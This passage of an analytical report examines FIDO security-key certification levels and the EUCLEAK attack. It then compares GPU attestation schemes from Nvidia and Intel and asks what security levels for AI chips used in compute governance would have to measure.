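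The other values are also debatable. A week may be too short for someone starting from the paper. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how hardware specialists at the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce EUCLEAK in late 2024, and calls the work "particularly crafty". Borrowing someone's security key unnoticed may also be harder than the "easy" rating suggests. Rating that factor "moderate" would raise the first total from 12 to 15 and remove the obligation to fix an L2 device, so this one judgment about access can decide whether a certificate is at risk.

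FIDO's table for L3+, which comes from the smart card industry, avoids part of this problem by scoring discovery and exploitation separately. Discovering EUCLEAK might score 5 points for taking more than a month, 5 for requiring an expert and 3 for requiring specialized equipment. Exploiting it might score 3 for taking up to a day, 4 for requiring an expert and 4 for the equipment. The total of 24 is rated Enhanced-Basic, while a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5 should resist every attack that scores below 31. The chips seem to have fallen short of their certified grade, even if several of these values are slightly too low.

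The smart card table gives at most 5 points for discovery time, however long the search lasts. This cap is more realistic for a published flaw, because later attackers don't have to repeat the research. The L1 and L2 table would be more useful if FIDO stated that the score covers only the effort of repeating an attack once it is public.

### What the metadata showed

EUCLEAK closely matches the definition of `USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE`, the warning that someone holding a device of the affected model can extract its keys. It is hard to tell from the public record whether FIDO issued that warning.

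Several affected models were certified at L2 when the attack became public. In a copy of Token2's metadata viewer from spring 2026, five Yubico models, three from the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series and two from the Security Key Series, were still listed at L2 with a status date of March 28, 2023. That date is more than a year before Yubico released the corrected firmware, so these models fall within its list of affected products. The viewer shows only a level and a date for each model, not its full list of status reports, and doesn't define the date. If it is when the entry's status last changed, then FIDO added no warning after the attack.

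The unchanged level is compatible with the policy. FIDO may have scored the attack as Moderate or harder, in which case nobody had to do anything. Or it may have scored the attack as Enhanced-Basic, and Yubico may have met the deadline by filing to certify the new firmware. The YubiKey 5Ci, on which Roche demonstrated the attack, had an L1 certificate from 2020, so a score of Enhanced-Basic would not have required a fix for that model. The same flaw in the same chip could therefore have put the FIPS models' certificates at risk without affecting the 5Ci's.

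Relying parties can at least separate old keys from new ones, because the corrected models have their own AAGUIDs. Many of the corrected models' L2 entries date from October to December 2024. A company worried about EUCLEAK could accept the corrected models and block the older ones. But a rule that only requires L2 would accept both, because they are certified at the same level.

### One component in many products

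Yubico and Swissbit have separate certificates, but the same flaw affected both because they had bought the same component. Infineon's library was also in Trusted Platform Modules for computers. Roche expected the flaw to affect other products that use Infineon's security chips, such as electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets, but had not tested them.

Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* describes an earlier case, in which a flaw in an Infineon library produced weak RSA keys. The flaw affected Trusted Platform Modules in millions of computers, as well as products from several makers of smart cards and security tokens, but it did not affect the FIDO functions of the YubiKey 4. In 2021, Roche and colleagues found a side-channel flaw in older chips from another manufacturer, NXP, and used it to attack Google's Titan Security Key, which took about ten hours with the device.

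Accepting several brands spreads a relying party's risk less when the brands share components. Suppose each of two brands has a 2% chance of being found to have a serious flaw in a given year. If their designs are independent, the chance that this happens to both is 0.04%. If the entire risk comes from a library they share, the chance is 2%, which is 50 times as high. Real products fall somewhere in between, since some flaws are in the shared component and others are in each vendor's own code.

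FIDO's levels don't measure this risk, and the metadata do little to reveal it. An entry can record that keys are in a "secure_element", but it has no dedicated field for the chip's manufacturer or library version. A relying party has to look for these details in a free-text description, other certificates or photographs of dismantled devices. The problem may be worst at L3+, where both commercial products use the same Infineon chip platform.

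Shared components also make it harder to warn every affected vendor. Yubico learned of EUCLEAK in April 2024, but Swissbit says it learned of it in September, the month Roche published the attack. Infineon was probably the only party that knew all of its affected customers. FIDO's secretariat can alert the vendors of other certified products only if it knows which components those products contain. Requiring vendors to list each product's security components, even if only the secretariat could see the list, would let it find every affected certificate on the day a report arrives.

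### Whether AI makes the scores outdated

Time and expertise make up much of the score for many attacks, and both depend on the tools available. AI models can now do a good deal of the programming and data analysis that once required a specialist, so a score that was accurate when FIDO calculated it can become too high even if the device hasn't changed.

AI should lower scores most for flaws in software. Suppose an expert (6 points) needs two months (7 points) to turn a bug in an authenticator app into a working attack, using standard equipment and with unlimited access to the app. The score is 13, which is rated Enhanced-Basic, and an L1 vendor has no duty to fix the bug. If AI lets a proficient programmer (3 points) do the same work in a week (1 point), the score falls to 4, which is rated Basic, and the vendor has 90 days to act.

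AI changes physical attacks less, because an attacker still has to obtain the device, open it and place a probe. But much of Roche's effort went into working out Infineon's algorithm from the measurements, and AI could plausibly shorten that kind of analysis. If a proficient person with AI could repeat EUCLEAK, the illustrative score would drop from 12 to 9. The attack would then be rated Basic, and L1 devices would need a fix too.

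This is a reason to recalculate scores more often, but not to abandon the method. The five factors still describe what an attacker needs, and when a computer supplies some of the expertise, the score can reflect that the attacker needs less of their own. FIDO already plans to recalculate a flaw's score more than once, and its members are supposed to review the whole process every six months.

The deadlines handle a change in score less well, because the secretariat sends a new notice that cancels the old one and restarts the countdown. Suppose an L2 vendor has used 140 of its 150 days for an Enhanced-Basic flaw when a new tool makes the attack Basic. The vendor now gets 90 days from the new notice, so its deadline moves from day 150 to day 230 even though the attack has become easier. FIDO could prevent this by keeping whichever deadline comes first.

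## What AI chips can attest today and who vouches for it

Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs can sign a statement about their identity and firmware, in a process similar to a security key's attestation. When a bank customer uses a security key, the bank itself checks the key's attestation using metadata from the FIDO Alliance, but a customer who rents a GPU usually depends on Nvidia to check Nvidia's own product.

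### One GPU attestation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital rents a cloud server with an Nvidia GPU. Before sending patient records, it wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Intel (2026) and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describe most of the steps that follow.

1. At the factory, Nvidia gives each GPU its own key pair and issues a certificate for the public key.
2. The hospital's software generates a random 32-byte number, the challenge, and gives it to the Nvidia driver on the rented server.
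3. The driver passes the challenge to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report containing the challenge and a set of *measurements*, such as hashes of its firmware.
4. The hospital's software sends the report and the GPU's certificates to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
5. The service checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia's root and that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It verifies the signature and confirms that the report contains the right challenge, so nobody can reuse an old report.
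6. The service fetches two signed files of *reference values*, the known-good measurements for the driver and for the firmware that starts the GPU. It checks the files' signatures and versions, then compares their values with the report.
7. The service signs a result, called a token, and returns it. If the token shows success, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its records.

Intel has published a sample token for two GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These are some of the fields for one of them:

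| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | The GPU's model |
| `ueid` | A 48-digit number | The identifier of this particular GPU |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | 590.48.01 | The driver version |
| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on, so the GPU starts only with software its maker controls |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | Debugging functions are off |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference values |

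The certificate for this GPU doesn't expire until December 31, 9999, so Nvidia has to revoke it if someone extracts the GPU's key. The token has fields for the revocation and its reason. Nvidia can also place a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the token. FIDO's May 2025 list of status values has no equivalent for a suspended device.

Each GPU has its own certificate, so Nvidia can stop trusting one GPU without affecting any others. This is impossible for most security keys because they share FIDO attestation keys. However, individual certificates reduce privacy by making each GPU identifiable, and Nvidia discloses that its service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. This matters less for a chip in a data center than for a person's security key.

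Some of the values guarantee less than their names suggest. Nvidia reports debugging only as "enabled" or "disabled". In an early draft of the token format, Mandyam (2021) defined "disabled" to mean that debugging is currently off. Under that definition, someone may have used the debugging functions since the GPU started, or may be able to turn them on later. The draft also had three stricter values, including one for functions that are permanently off.

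A "success" result also doesn't by itself show what was measured. Nvidia's results follow RFC 9711, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for attestation tokens. In it, the IETF acknowledges that it can't standardize what different systems measure, so the recipient has to ask the maker what the measurements covered. One vendor might measure every piece of firmware on a chip and another only the firmware that starts the chip, and both could report "success".

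### Location and use

The latest version of Nvidia's list has 31 fields for each GPU, covering identity, certificates, firmware, the driver and a few settings. None gives the GPU's location, its workload or the result of an outside evaluation.

RFC 9711 includes a standard field for location. Mandyam's draft defined it as latitude and longitude, with optional details such as accuracy, and allowed for a satellite fix that was hours old. A GPU in a server rack has to get its coordinates from other equipment, which the chip's owner may control. The signature would prove only that the GPU signed those coordinates, so they could still be false.

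The IP addresses that Nvidia collects might suggest which country a request comes from. But if the request travels through a private network or another company's verification service, Nvidia would presumably see the intermediary's address instead. The token also doesn't include the address, so a regulator who receives the token can't see it. Nvidia's separate Fleet Intelligence software is supposed to verify location, but the token described here doesn't include its findings.

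The standard also has an "intended use" field, which describes the purpose of the token, such as registering a device for a service. It does not describe what the chip is computing.

The server's main processor can provide some evidence about use. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) create a *confidential virtual machine*, a protected environment whose memory the cloud operator should not be able to read. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026), by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a common format for results that cover both such a machine and Nvidia GPUs. The results include a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and four more values that can record software loaded later.

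If an operator promises that a server will run only a certain chatbot, a regulator who knows the hash of the chatbot's software could use attestation to check that the virtual machine started with that software. This works only for software that the regulator knows and that has a narrow purpose. A general-purpose AI toolkit produces the same hash whether its user trains a weapons model or a translation model. The attestation also describes only the moment it was collected, and it does not cover GPUs outside that virtual machine.

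Large training runs are harder still, because they need thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, and Kostal and colleagues assume that the GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links. Nvidia's token has an optional field that identifies a GPU's connections to the switch chips linking it to other GPUs. This could help a verifier determine how a cluster is wired, but not what it is training.

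### The roles in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, the IETF's general architecture for attestation, divides the work into roles, and one company can fill several of them. The table compares who fills each role in a typical FIDO login and in the hospital example.

| Role | Task | FIDO login | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | Security key | GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can sign reliably | Manufacturer | Nvidia |
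| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good values | Manufacturer, through FIDO's metadata | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | Bank | Nvidia |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | Bank | Hospital |

In RFC 9334, the "verifier" is whoever compares the evidence with the reference values, and a regulator that only receives a token from Nvidia's service is a "relying party". The regulator becomes a verifier if it checks the GPU's report directly.

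An *endorsement* is a secure statement in which someone, typically the manufacturer according to the IETF, vouches for the attester's signing ability. The manufacturer suits this role because only it was present when the key went into the chip. One example is the certificate Nvidia issues for each GPU. Nvidia is also the natural source of reference values for firmware it wrote.

Nvidia's dual role as manufacturer and verifier is common enough to be a recognized pattern. A draft of RFC 9711 (Lundblade, 2024) supports the use of tokens that only the manufacturer's own service can check. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, lists a "Combined Endorser and Verifier" among the patterns in *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review.

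This combination may be acceptable to the hospital, because it has already decided to trust Nvidia's hardware and its main concern is a dishonest cloud operator. Nvidia's check would catch an operator who installed altered firmware or a counterfeit GPU.

It gives much weaker protection against Nvidia's own mistakes. A successful comparison shows that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia released, but not that the firmware is secure. If an approved version has a serious bug, every GPU running it will keep passing until Nvidia withdraws the reference values or revokes a certificate. A treaty body with members from rival countries would also have to rely on one American company's claims about American chips, with no independent finding to check them against.

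### When another company runs the verifier

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can check a server's processor and its GPUs together. Checking the GPU alone is not enough, because the processor controls the data that reach it, and a genuine GPU offers little protection if the server's operator can read those data first.

To check an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU together, Intel's client software collects evidence from the confidential virtual machine and from the GPU's driver, and sends both sets to Intel. Intel verifies the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, which returns a token with its findings. Intel checks the certificate behind that token and places the token inside its own. The customer receives one result containing Intel's findings about the processor and Nvidia's findings about the GPU.

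Each company is therefore still judging its own product. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local verifier, which compares the GPU's measurements without sending them to Nvidia. This reduces dependence on Nvidia's service during each check, but the reference values and certificate status still come from Nvidia. The local verifier could catch an error in Nvidia's comparison software but not one in the reference values.

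Under Nvidia's instructions, Trustee, an open-source verifier, connects to Nvidia's own service for GPU evidence. Alibaba Cloud's attestation service issues its own results for Nvidia GPUs. A Chinese company can thus vouch for a result about an American chip, though that result is no more independent than the reference values used to produce it.

With several verifiers, a customer may have to handle results in several formats. Kostal and colleagues' format is meant to let customers apply one policy to results from any verifier. It has a field for whether the components are *bound*, meaning provably part of the same system. Without binding, an operator could combine evidence from a protected virtual machine with evidence from a genuine GPU in another building, while the virtual machine uses a different GPU. Under the basic policy, the customer releases its secrets only if every component passes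 and all of them are bound together.

The format also has a field for Microsoft's verdict on whether a virtual machine meets the baseline for its Azure cloud, which means Microsoft is assessing its own service. Customers can rely less on that verdict by examining the underlying measurements, which are included in the same result.

### How the vendors compare

In the table below, "not checked" leaves a question open. It doesn't mean that a product lacks the feature or certificate.

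| Vendor | What can be attested | Who verifies | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Identity, firmware, driver and some settings of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia, Alibaba Cloud, or Intel using Nvidia's service or data | No field for one in the token. FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria and S.A.F.E.: not checked |
| Intel | Platform and firmware of processors with TDX, and software in a confidential virtual machine. AI accelerators: not checked | Intel, or another verifier using Intel's data | No field for one in the proposed common format. FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria and S.A.F.E.: not checked |
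| AMD | AI accelerators: not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google | AI accelerators: not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon | AI accelerators: not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Huawei | AI accelerators: not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

AMD's server processors can attest to protected virtual machines, and Amazon's servers can attest to isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves. These features don't show what the companies' AI accelerators can attest.

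Google and Amazon raise an additional problem because they both design AI chips and rent them out. When Nvidia makes the chip and someone else runs the data center, the two would have to cooperate to deceive a customer. The Trusted Computing Group makes this point in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) and notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Such a provider could make the chip, publish the reference values, run the verifier and operate the data center, leaving the customer only the role of relying party, so its customers would benefit most from an outside evaluation.

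### Attaching an outside evaluation

A firmware hash has no meaning by itself. The Trusted Computing Group argues that tying it to something like an audit gives it meaning, and that one vetted audit could serve all of a vendor's cloud customers. FIDO certifies authenticators centrally for the same economic reason. Several existing mechanisms could connect an attestation to such an audit.

#### Letters of approval

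The `dloas` field in RFC 9711 contains only pointers to digital letters of approval, which are documents describing certifications a device has received. In an email to the IETF's attestation working group, Lundblade (2021), one of the standard's editors, said the field could work with certificates from FIDO, Common Criteria, NIST and several other programs. He compared certification to a building inspection, which checks that builders used strong beams properly.

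Hannes Tschofenig, then at Arm, had objected that "a compromised device would lie about its certificate level". The verifier would need its own copy of the information to check the device's answer, so the answer would add little. Lundblade replied that the letter was meant mainly for the verifier's results, not the device's own evidence. Smith (2021), an Intel engineer, also read it as a way to convey an endorsement.

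Tschofenig's objection is sound, and FIDO avoids the problem because the bank looks up a security key's certification level in the metadata. A GPU verifier could likewise authenticate the chip, find its certificate in a trusted database and add the letter of approval to the token.

#### Arm's certification reference

Arm's attestation token for its Platform Security Architecture (PSA), designed largely for small connected devices, can include a *certification reference*. This number identifies the product's entry in the database of PSA Certified, a program that grades chips at several levels. A verifier can use it to look up what a laboratory tested.

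The PSA reference is the closest existing equivalent to FIDO's lookup, but it covers one family of products under one program. Since the device supplies the reference, the verifier also has to check that the database entry describes the same chip. Otherwise a weak device could present a strong device's reference.

#### S.A.F.E. reviews

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, runs a review program called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A device vendor hires an approved security firm to examine a product's firmware. The firm then publishes a short, signed report that lists the firmware's hash and the problems it found.

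The hash makes these reports useful for attestation. Suppose a firm reviews version 5 of a GPU's firmware. When a GPU attests to that version, a verifier can match the hash to the report and tell the customer who reviewed the firmware and when. If the vendor releases version 6, the hash no longer matches, so the verifier can't mistakenly apply the old review to the new code. FIDO's rules are vaguer about later firmware.

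Under exact matching, a vendor that updates its firmware every month would need a review every month, or most of its chips would run unreviewed code. Customers might delay a security fix to keep a reviewed version. A quick review of only the changes, like FIDO's delta certification, would reduce this problem.

In S.A.F.E., as in FIDO certification, the vendor pays the reviewer, which creates a conflict of interest. S.A.F.E. reports describe findings but don't assign a grade like FIDO's L1 or L3. A specialist may prefer this, since a list of flaws is more informative than a level, but a regulator comparing four vendors would have to interpret the reports or pay someone to do it.

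#### Signed reference manifests

The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is an IETF format for signed files of reference values and endorsements, which manufacturers can use to publish their known-good measurements. In the result format from Kostal and colleagues, Nvidia's part lists which components matched a CoRIM file, which were missing from it and which had the wrong values. This is more useful than a single "success" because the customer can see what the comparison covered.

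A laboratory, as well as the manufacturer, could sign a manifest stating that any GPU of a certain model with a certain firmware hash has passed the laboratory's evaluation. The verifier would apply that statement only to GPUs whose attestation matches both the model and the hash. CoRIM could therefore deliver certification results for many vendors in one format, but someone would still have to produce the results and decide which laboratories to trust.

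#### The Trusted Computing Group's framework

An AI server contains parts from many suppliers, each of which may sign its own manifest. In its 2026 draft, the Trusted Computing Group describes a *multi-endorser manifest*, in which the company that assembles the server combines these manifests. The assembler can copy the suppliers' values into one file and sign that file. The verifier then needs to trust only the assembler's key, but it relies on the assembler to copy the values correctly. The assembler may also have to reissue the file whenever a component changes.

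This approach could help with the shared-component problem that the EUCLEAK attack exposed in FIDO's system. If a server manifest recorded each component's supplier and version, a verifier could search for every system containing a flawed part.

Under the draft, a new manifest doesn't automatically cancel an older one, since some devices may still legitimately use the earlier firmware. A vendor can revoke one manifest by its identifier, or revoke the signing certificate, which invalidates every manifest signed with that key.

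The Trusted Computing Group accepts that attestation can't automatically establish all of a device's trustworthiness. Some of it has to come from design reviews, factory audits and physical security. Its draft framework lets a verifier pass information about a component's origin to customers and auditors, but the part on origins doesn't define levels for grading the evidence.

### The security level that the IETF removed

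Early drafts of RFC 9711 did have a security-level field, with a direct connection to FIDO. Mandyam's February 2021 draft defined four values:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1. Unrestricted | Some protection for the attestation key, with no further conditions |
| 2. Restricted | A system with a limited purpose, such as a camera or a Wi-Fi component |
| 3. Secure restricted | An environment that meets the criteria in FIDO's list of restricted operating environments |
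| 4. Hardware | Substantial protection against someone who has captured the device and can take it apart |

Mandyam compared these values to FIDO's key protection types, not to its certification levels. The draft called the field "solely a self-claim" by the maker and said it was no substitute for certification under a scheme such as FIPS 140 or Common Criteria.

The field was contentious for more than a year. The IETF's *EAT* slides for a July 2021 meeting said it was "not clear" how relying parties would use the level, and recommended removing the language about FIDO. Another open question was who should assign a level to one component of a larger device. In March 2022, the field was still listed among the topics that needed agreement.

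By July 2022, the editors had narrowed the field in the IETF's draft so that the level described only the intended design. That month, Orman (2022) reviewed the previous version for the IETF's security directorate and commented on the field. When the working group discussed those comments in September, the field was already gone, according to the IETF's minutes. The final standard, published in 2025, does not include it.

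The minutes give no reason for the removal, but the earlier objections suggest one. A maker could declare level 4 without showing that its protections worked, so a customer comparing two vendors would mostly learn which one rated itself more generously. Restricting the field to the intended design made it more accurate but even less useful, because it would not reflect a flaw like EUCLEAK, where a product fails to achieve its intended design.

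Assigning one certification level to an AI server would be especially hard because its processor, GPU and network card might each qualify for a different level, and an attacker may need to break only the weakest. FIDO mostly avoids this problem by defining a boundary around one authenticator and certifying everything inside it.

The IETF's experience is evidence against letting AI chips declare their own security levels, but not strong evidence against levels like FIDO's, which above L1 depend on a laboratory rather than the device's own claim.

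### Which parts of FIDO's system have a counterpart

The technical parts of FIDO's system largely exist for AI chips already, but the institutions that compare vendors mostly do not. The table covers the Nvidia and Intel schemes and related standards.

| Part of FIDO's system | Counterpart for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Attestation key with the maker's certificate | Yes, and Nvidia's certificates identify individual GPUs |
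| Identifier for each model | Yes |
| Earliest trustworthy firmware version | Yes, with exact measurements as well as version numbers |
| Warnings about flaws | Partly, through revoked certificates and Intel's security advisories |
| Review by outside laboratories | Partly, through voluntary programs such as S.A.F.E. |
| Listing of outside certificates | Partly, since standard formats exist but Nvidia's token has no field for them |
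| One signed file covering many vendors | No. Nvidia and Intel each publish their own data |
| Shared security levels | No |
| Common deadlines for responding to flaws | No |

Intel's warnings come closest to FIDO's status reports. In the format from Kostal and colleagues, a result can include the status of the processor's security-critical components, the date of the version evaluated and the numbers of the Intel advisories that explain the status. A customer can see that a server needs an update and look up the flaw responsible. This information arrives with every attestation, so the customer doesn't have to search a separate file.

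However, Intel writes the advisories and decides the status of its own product. FIDO issues warnings about competing vendors' products using one set of definitions for all of them. If Intel and Nvidia describe similar flaws differently, a customer has no common scale for comparing them.

Rejecting an AI chip also costs far more than rejecting a FIDO security key. A customer can replace a €50 key in a few days, but the Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal could cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. AI supercomputers have almost no spare parts, so widespread failures could leave a whole machine idle. Operators will therefore press for lenient rules, and a vendor that issues its own warnings has a commercial reason to agree.

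## What a security level for an AI chip would have to measure

The owner of a security key normally wants it to stay secure, because anyone who copies its login key can get into the owner's accounts. The owner of an AI chip may instead want to break its security. For example, a company that has moved chips to a country where it isn't allowed to use them has a reason to extract their signing keys and fake their location reports. Its engineers can work on the chips in their own building for as long as they like, perhaps with a government's help, so some of the obstacles to attacking a stolen security key wouldn't hinder them.

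### How ownership changes the attack score

FIDO rates an attack by adding up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. The access score changes most when the attacker owns the device. In the table for L1 and L2, difficult access adds 10 points and unlimited access adds none. Suppose an attack requires an expert (6 points), a week (1), specialized equipment (4) and only public knowledge (0). Access might count as difficult for a thief who must borrow a security key and return it unnoticed. The total would then be 21, which FIDO rates as High. The same attack on the same key by its owner totals 11, which FIDO rates as Enhanced-Basic.

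At L3+, the FIDO Alliance uses a table from the smart card industry that measures access by the number of samples an attacker needs. Needing more than 100 samples adds 3 points for discovering the attack and 6 for carrying it out. A data center with 10,000 accelerators could ruin 100 of them and lose only 1% of its capacity. Without those 9 points, an attack that scored 31 (High) would score 22 (Enhanced-Basic).

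An owner still needs time, expertise and equipment to carry out an attack, but a state can obtain all three. An attack that takes several experts (8), several kinds of custom-built equipment (9) and more than six months (19) scores 36 in the L1 and L2 table. That is far into the "Beyond High" range, where FIDO never requires a fix. A government might pay for such an attack if it could then train a prohibited model unnoticed.

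Secrecy about the design may not help either. Critical design knowledge adds 11 points, but a state could order a chip designer within its borders to hand over the documents. A treaty body should therefore give little credit for secrecy when the designer and the suspected cheat are in the same country.

FIDO's table for L1+ also includes *replicability*, which adds as many as 6 points if an attack is hard to repeat on other copies of the product. It should count for much more with AI chips, because training a large AI model takes thousands of them. If extracting a key takes a week of laboratory work, someone who wants to hide 10,000 chips needs only that week when one key works for every chip of that type, but 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years on one test bench, when each chip's key must be extracted separately.

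### Companies, armed groups and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers. The table adds the closest FIDO level for each tier.

| Attacker | Typical attacks | Closest FIDO level |
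|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding license costs or reporting rules | Altering firmware, exploiting mistakes in license checks, disguising workloads | L2 |
| Well-funded non-state group in a permissive country | Measuring power use or radiation to extract keys, disturbing the voltage to corrupt a check | L3 |
| Nation-state | Opening the chip, probing or rewiring its circuits, planting a backdoor during design or manufacture | L3+, except for the backdoor |

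FIDO's levels only loosely match what a security level for an AI chip would have to measure. An L2 evaluation includes no penetration test, and no FIDO level covers disguised workloads. FIDO's example of an L3 attacker is a skilled amateur who works for hours to days, while a well-funded group could continue for months. L3+ covers attacks on an opened chip, but it requires resistance only to "moderate" attack potential, which a state laboratory could exceed.

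Ansari considers a backdoor the more serious threat from states because it affects an entire production run. FIDO describes its levels mainly in terms of attacks on finished devices. The Common Criteria evaluations behind L3 and L3+ can include checks of the sites where a chip is developed and made, but a treaty body would need to examine the factory much more closely than a bank does.

Current accelerators have some of the defenses that the lowest tier calls for, such as signed firmware and secure boot. Their designers had in mind cloud customers who share a machine but never touch it. Ansari quotes a report by the research organization RAND, which found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that recovered attestation keys from server processors. An AI chip should therefore start at a level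 that certifies protection only against software attacks, and move up only after passing physical tests.

### Revealing tampering or preventing it

Ansari argues that a governed chip doesn't have to withstand every attack. Against companies and non-state groups, it has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against a state, it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, for example in a cross-section of the chip or a discrepancy in a chip registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material to show whether anyone has opened them, though the seals don't prevent it.

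Ansari finds it implausible that even a state would open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and random sampling is good at detecting cheating on that scale. If a state has altered 100 of its 10,000 declared chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it has altered only 10, the chance falls to about 26%. Missing those 10 matters little if each altered chip can be used to forge only its own attestations, but it matters a great deal if the state has extracted a secret that works on every chip.

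Evidence of tampering also helps only if someone can inspect the chip. A treaty may let inspectors into data centers, but nobody inspects a smuggled chip. Some attacks also leave no mark on the silicon. EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on YubiKeys, only required a probe close to the security chip, so a cross-section would not have revealed it. A chip that relies on evidence of tampering therefore still has to resist side-channel attacks.

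Other researchers want stronger protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls robust defenses against tampering essential, potentially even against state-level attackers. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) proposes an enclosure that detects interference, wipes the secrets inside and disables the chip.

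The best reason to use an enclosure that disables the chip when it detects tampering is that inspectors may find the evidence too late. A state that can train a prohibited model in three months could finish long before a yearly inspection finds the altered chips. Disabling the chips could prevent the training. But a false alarm would destroy expensive hardware, and an owner with plenty of spare chips can keep experimenting until one fails to detect the intrusion. According to Ansari, the designers of one such enclosure concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security".

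*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats all verification tools as imperfect and combines several, so it depends less on any single device. One of its schemes uses special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that the states involved have jointly verified. A weakness in the AI chip might not defeat this scheme, because the other equipment could expose a false report.

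For a treaty with regular inspections, evidence of tampering seems a more realistic goal than a chip no state can break. Such evidence is nearly useless against smuggling, where only tamper resistance or automatic shutdown would help. A certificate should therefore list the attacks a chip resists separately from those it only reveals. FIPS 140 already makes a similar distinction between its level 2 and its higher levels.

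### Where to draw the boundary

A laboratory can evaluate a whole security key because the device is small and has few functions. FIDO's boundary excludes cloud services and computer networks, but an AI chip's governance features may depend on them. O'Gara and colleagues define the relevant hardware to include network cards and switches, and they expect that changes to firmware or drivers alone could provide some features.

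A laboratory that examined only an AI chip could say that the chip's key is hard to extract, but not that a claim about its location is right. In one proposed method for checking location, a server at a known address sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. If the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 300 kilometers away, because light travels only 600 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. This conclusion depends on the chip's key, but also on the server's clock, its true location and the security of its software.

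Counting the chips in a training cluster involves even more equipment. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between components so that a verifier can check which components are working together. Each participating network card and switch then needs protection too. Common Criteria can accommodate this in principle, since its *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* defines a "distributed" product as one made of several components that operate as a logical whole. But data centers differ in their chips and wiring, so a certificate for one arrangement would provide little assurance about another.

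Even a single accelerator is harder to enclose than a security key. The FIDO Alliance gives examples, which it calls purely illustrative, of the levels that different hardware might reach. In these examples, a phone processor with its memory on separate silicon in the same package is at L2 by default, or L3 with a suitable outside certificate. The top level, L3+, appears only for smart card chips, which have processor and memory on one piece of silicon, and for larger chips with strong encryption and integrity protection for their memory. Many AI accelerators have separate memory in the same package, so by analogy they would need strong memory protection to be candidates for L3+.

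### Certifying one component and reusing it

At L3 and L3+, FIDO builds on a security component that another scheme has already certified. An accelerator could do the same with a *root of trust*, a small circuit that holds the chip's identity key and signs its measurements. A laboratory would test this circuit thoroughly, and several vendors could use it.

Some schemes already certify the security subsystem of a larger chip. PSA Certified (2024) does this for chips in small connected devices. A laboratory spends a fixed time testing whether the subsystem withstands software and physical attacks that score up to 20, which corresponds to Enhanced-Basic in the smart card industry's method. FIDO requires the same grade at L3.

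FIDO is less demanding at L2. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Allowed Restricted Operating Environments List* (2025), any operating system that runs on Arm's TrustZone hardware qualifies as a restricted environment. Approving a whole class of products saves money but provides no evidence about how well a particular manufacturer built its version, so it would be a poor basis for trusting a chip whose owner may attack it.

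The most relevant candidate for AI chips is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that began in the Open Compute Project. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organization, maintains the code. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a deliberately minimal block for processors and other chips in cloud data centers. The block is among the first parts of the chip to start. The rest of the chip sends it measurements of the firmware and settings that it loads, and Caliptra stores these measurements and signs them with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip.

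Caliptra fits FIDO's approach well in several ways. It is small, and chip designers are supposed to use the reference code without changes, so much of one evaluation could apply to competing products. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says that reviewers have audited its circuit design and firmware under the Open Compute Project's review program, S.A.F.E. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia were due to speak in Caliptra-related sessions at an industry conference in October. This shows wide interest in Caliptra, but some of these companies' accelerators may not contain it.

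Caliptra doesn't yet have the kind of certificate that FIDO would reuse. The 2025 presentation calls it "CMVP capable", which means it could go through the government program that issues FIPS 140 validations. For the 2026 conference, Samsung engineers planned a talk on closing the gaps between FIPS requirements and Caliptra's feature for managing storage encryption keys.

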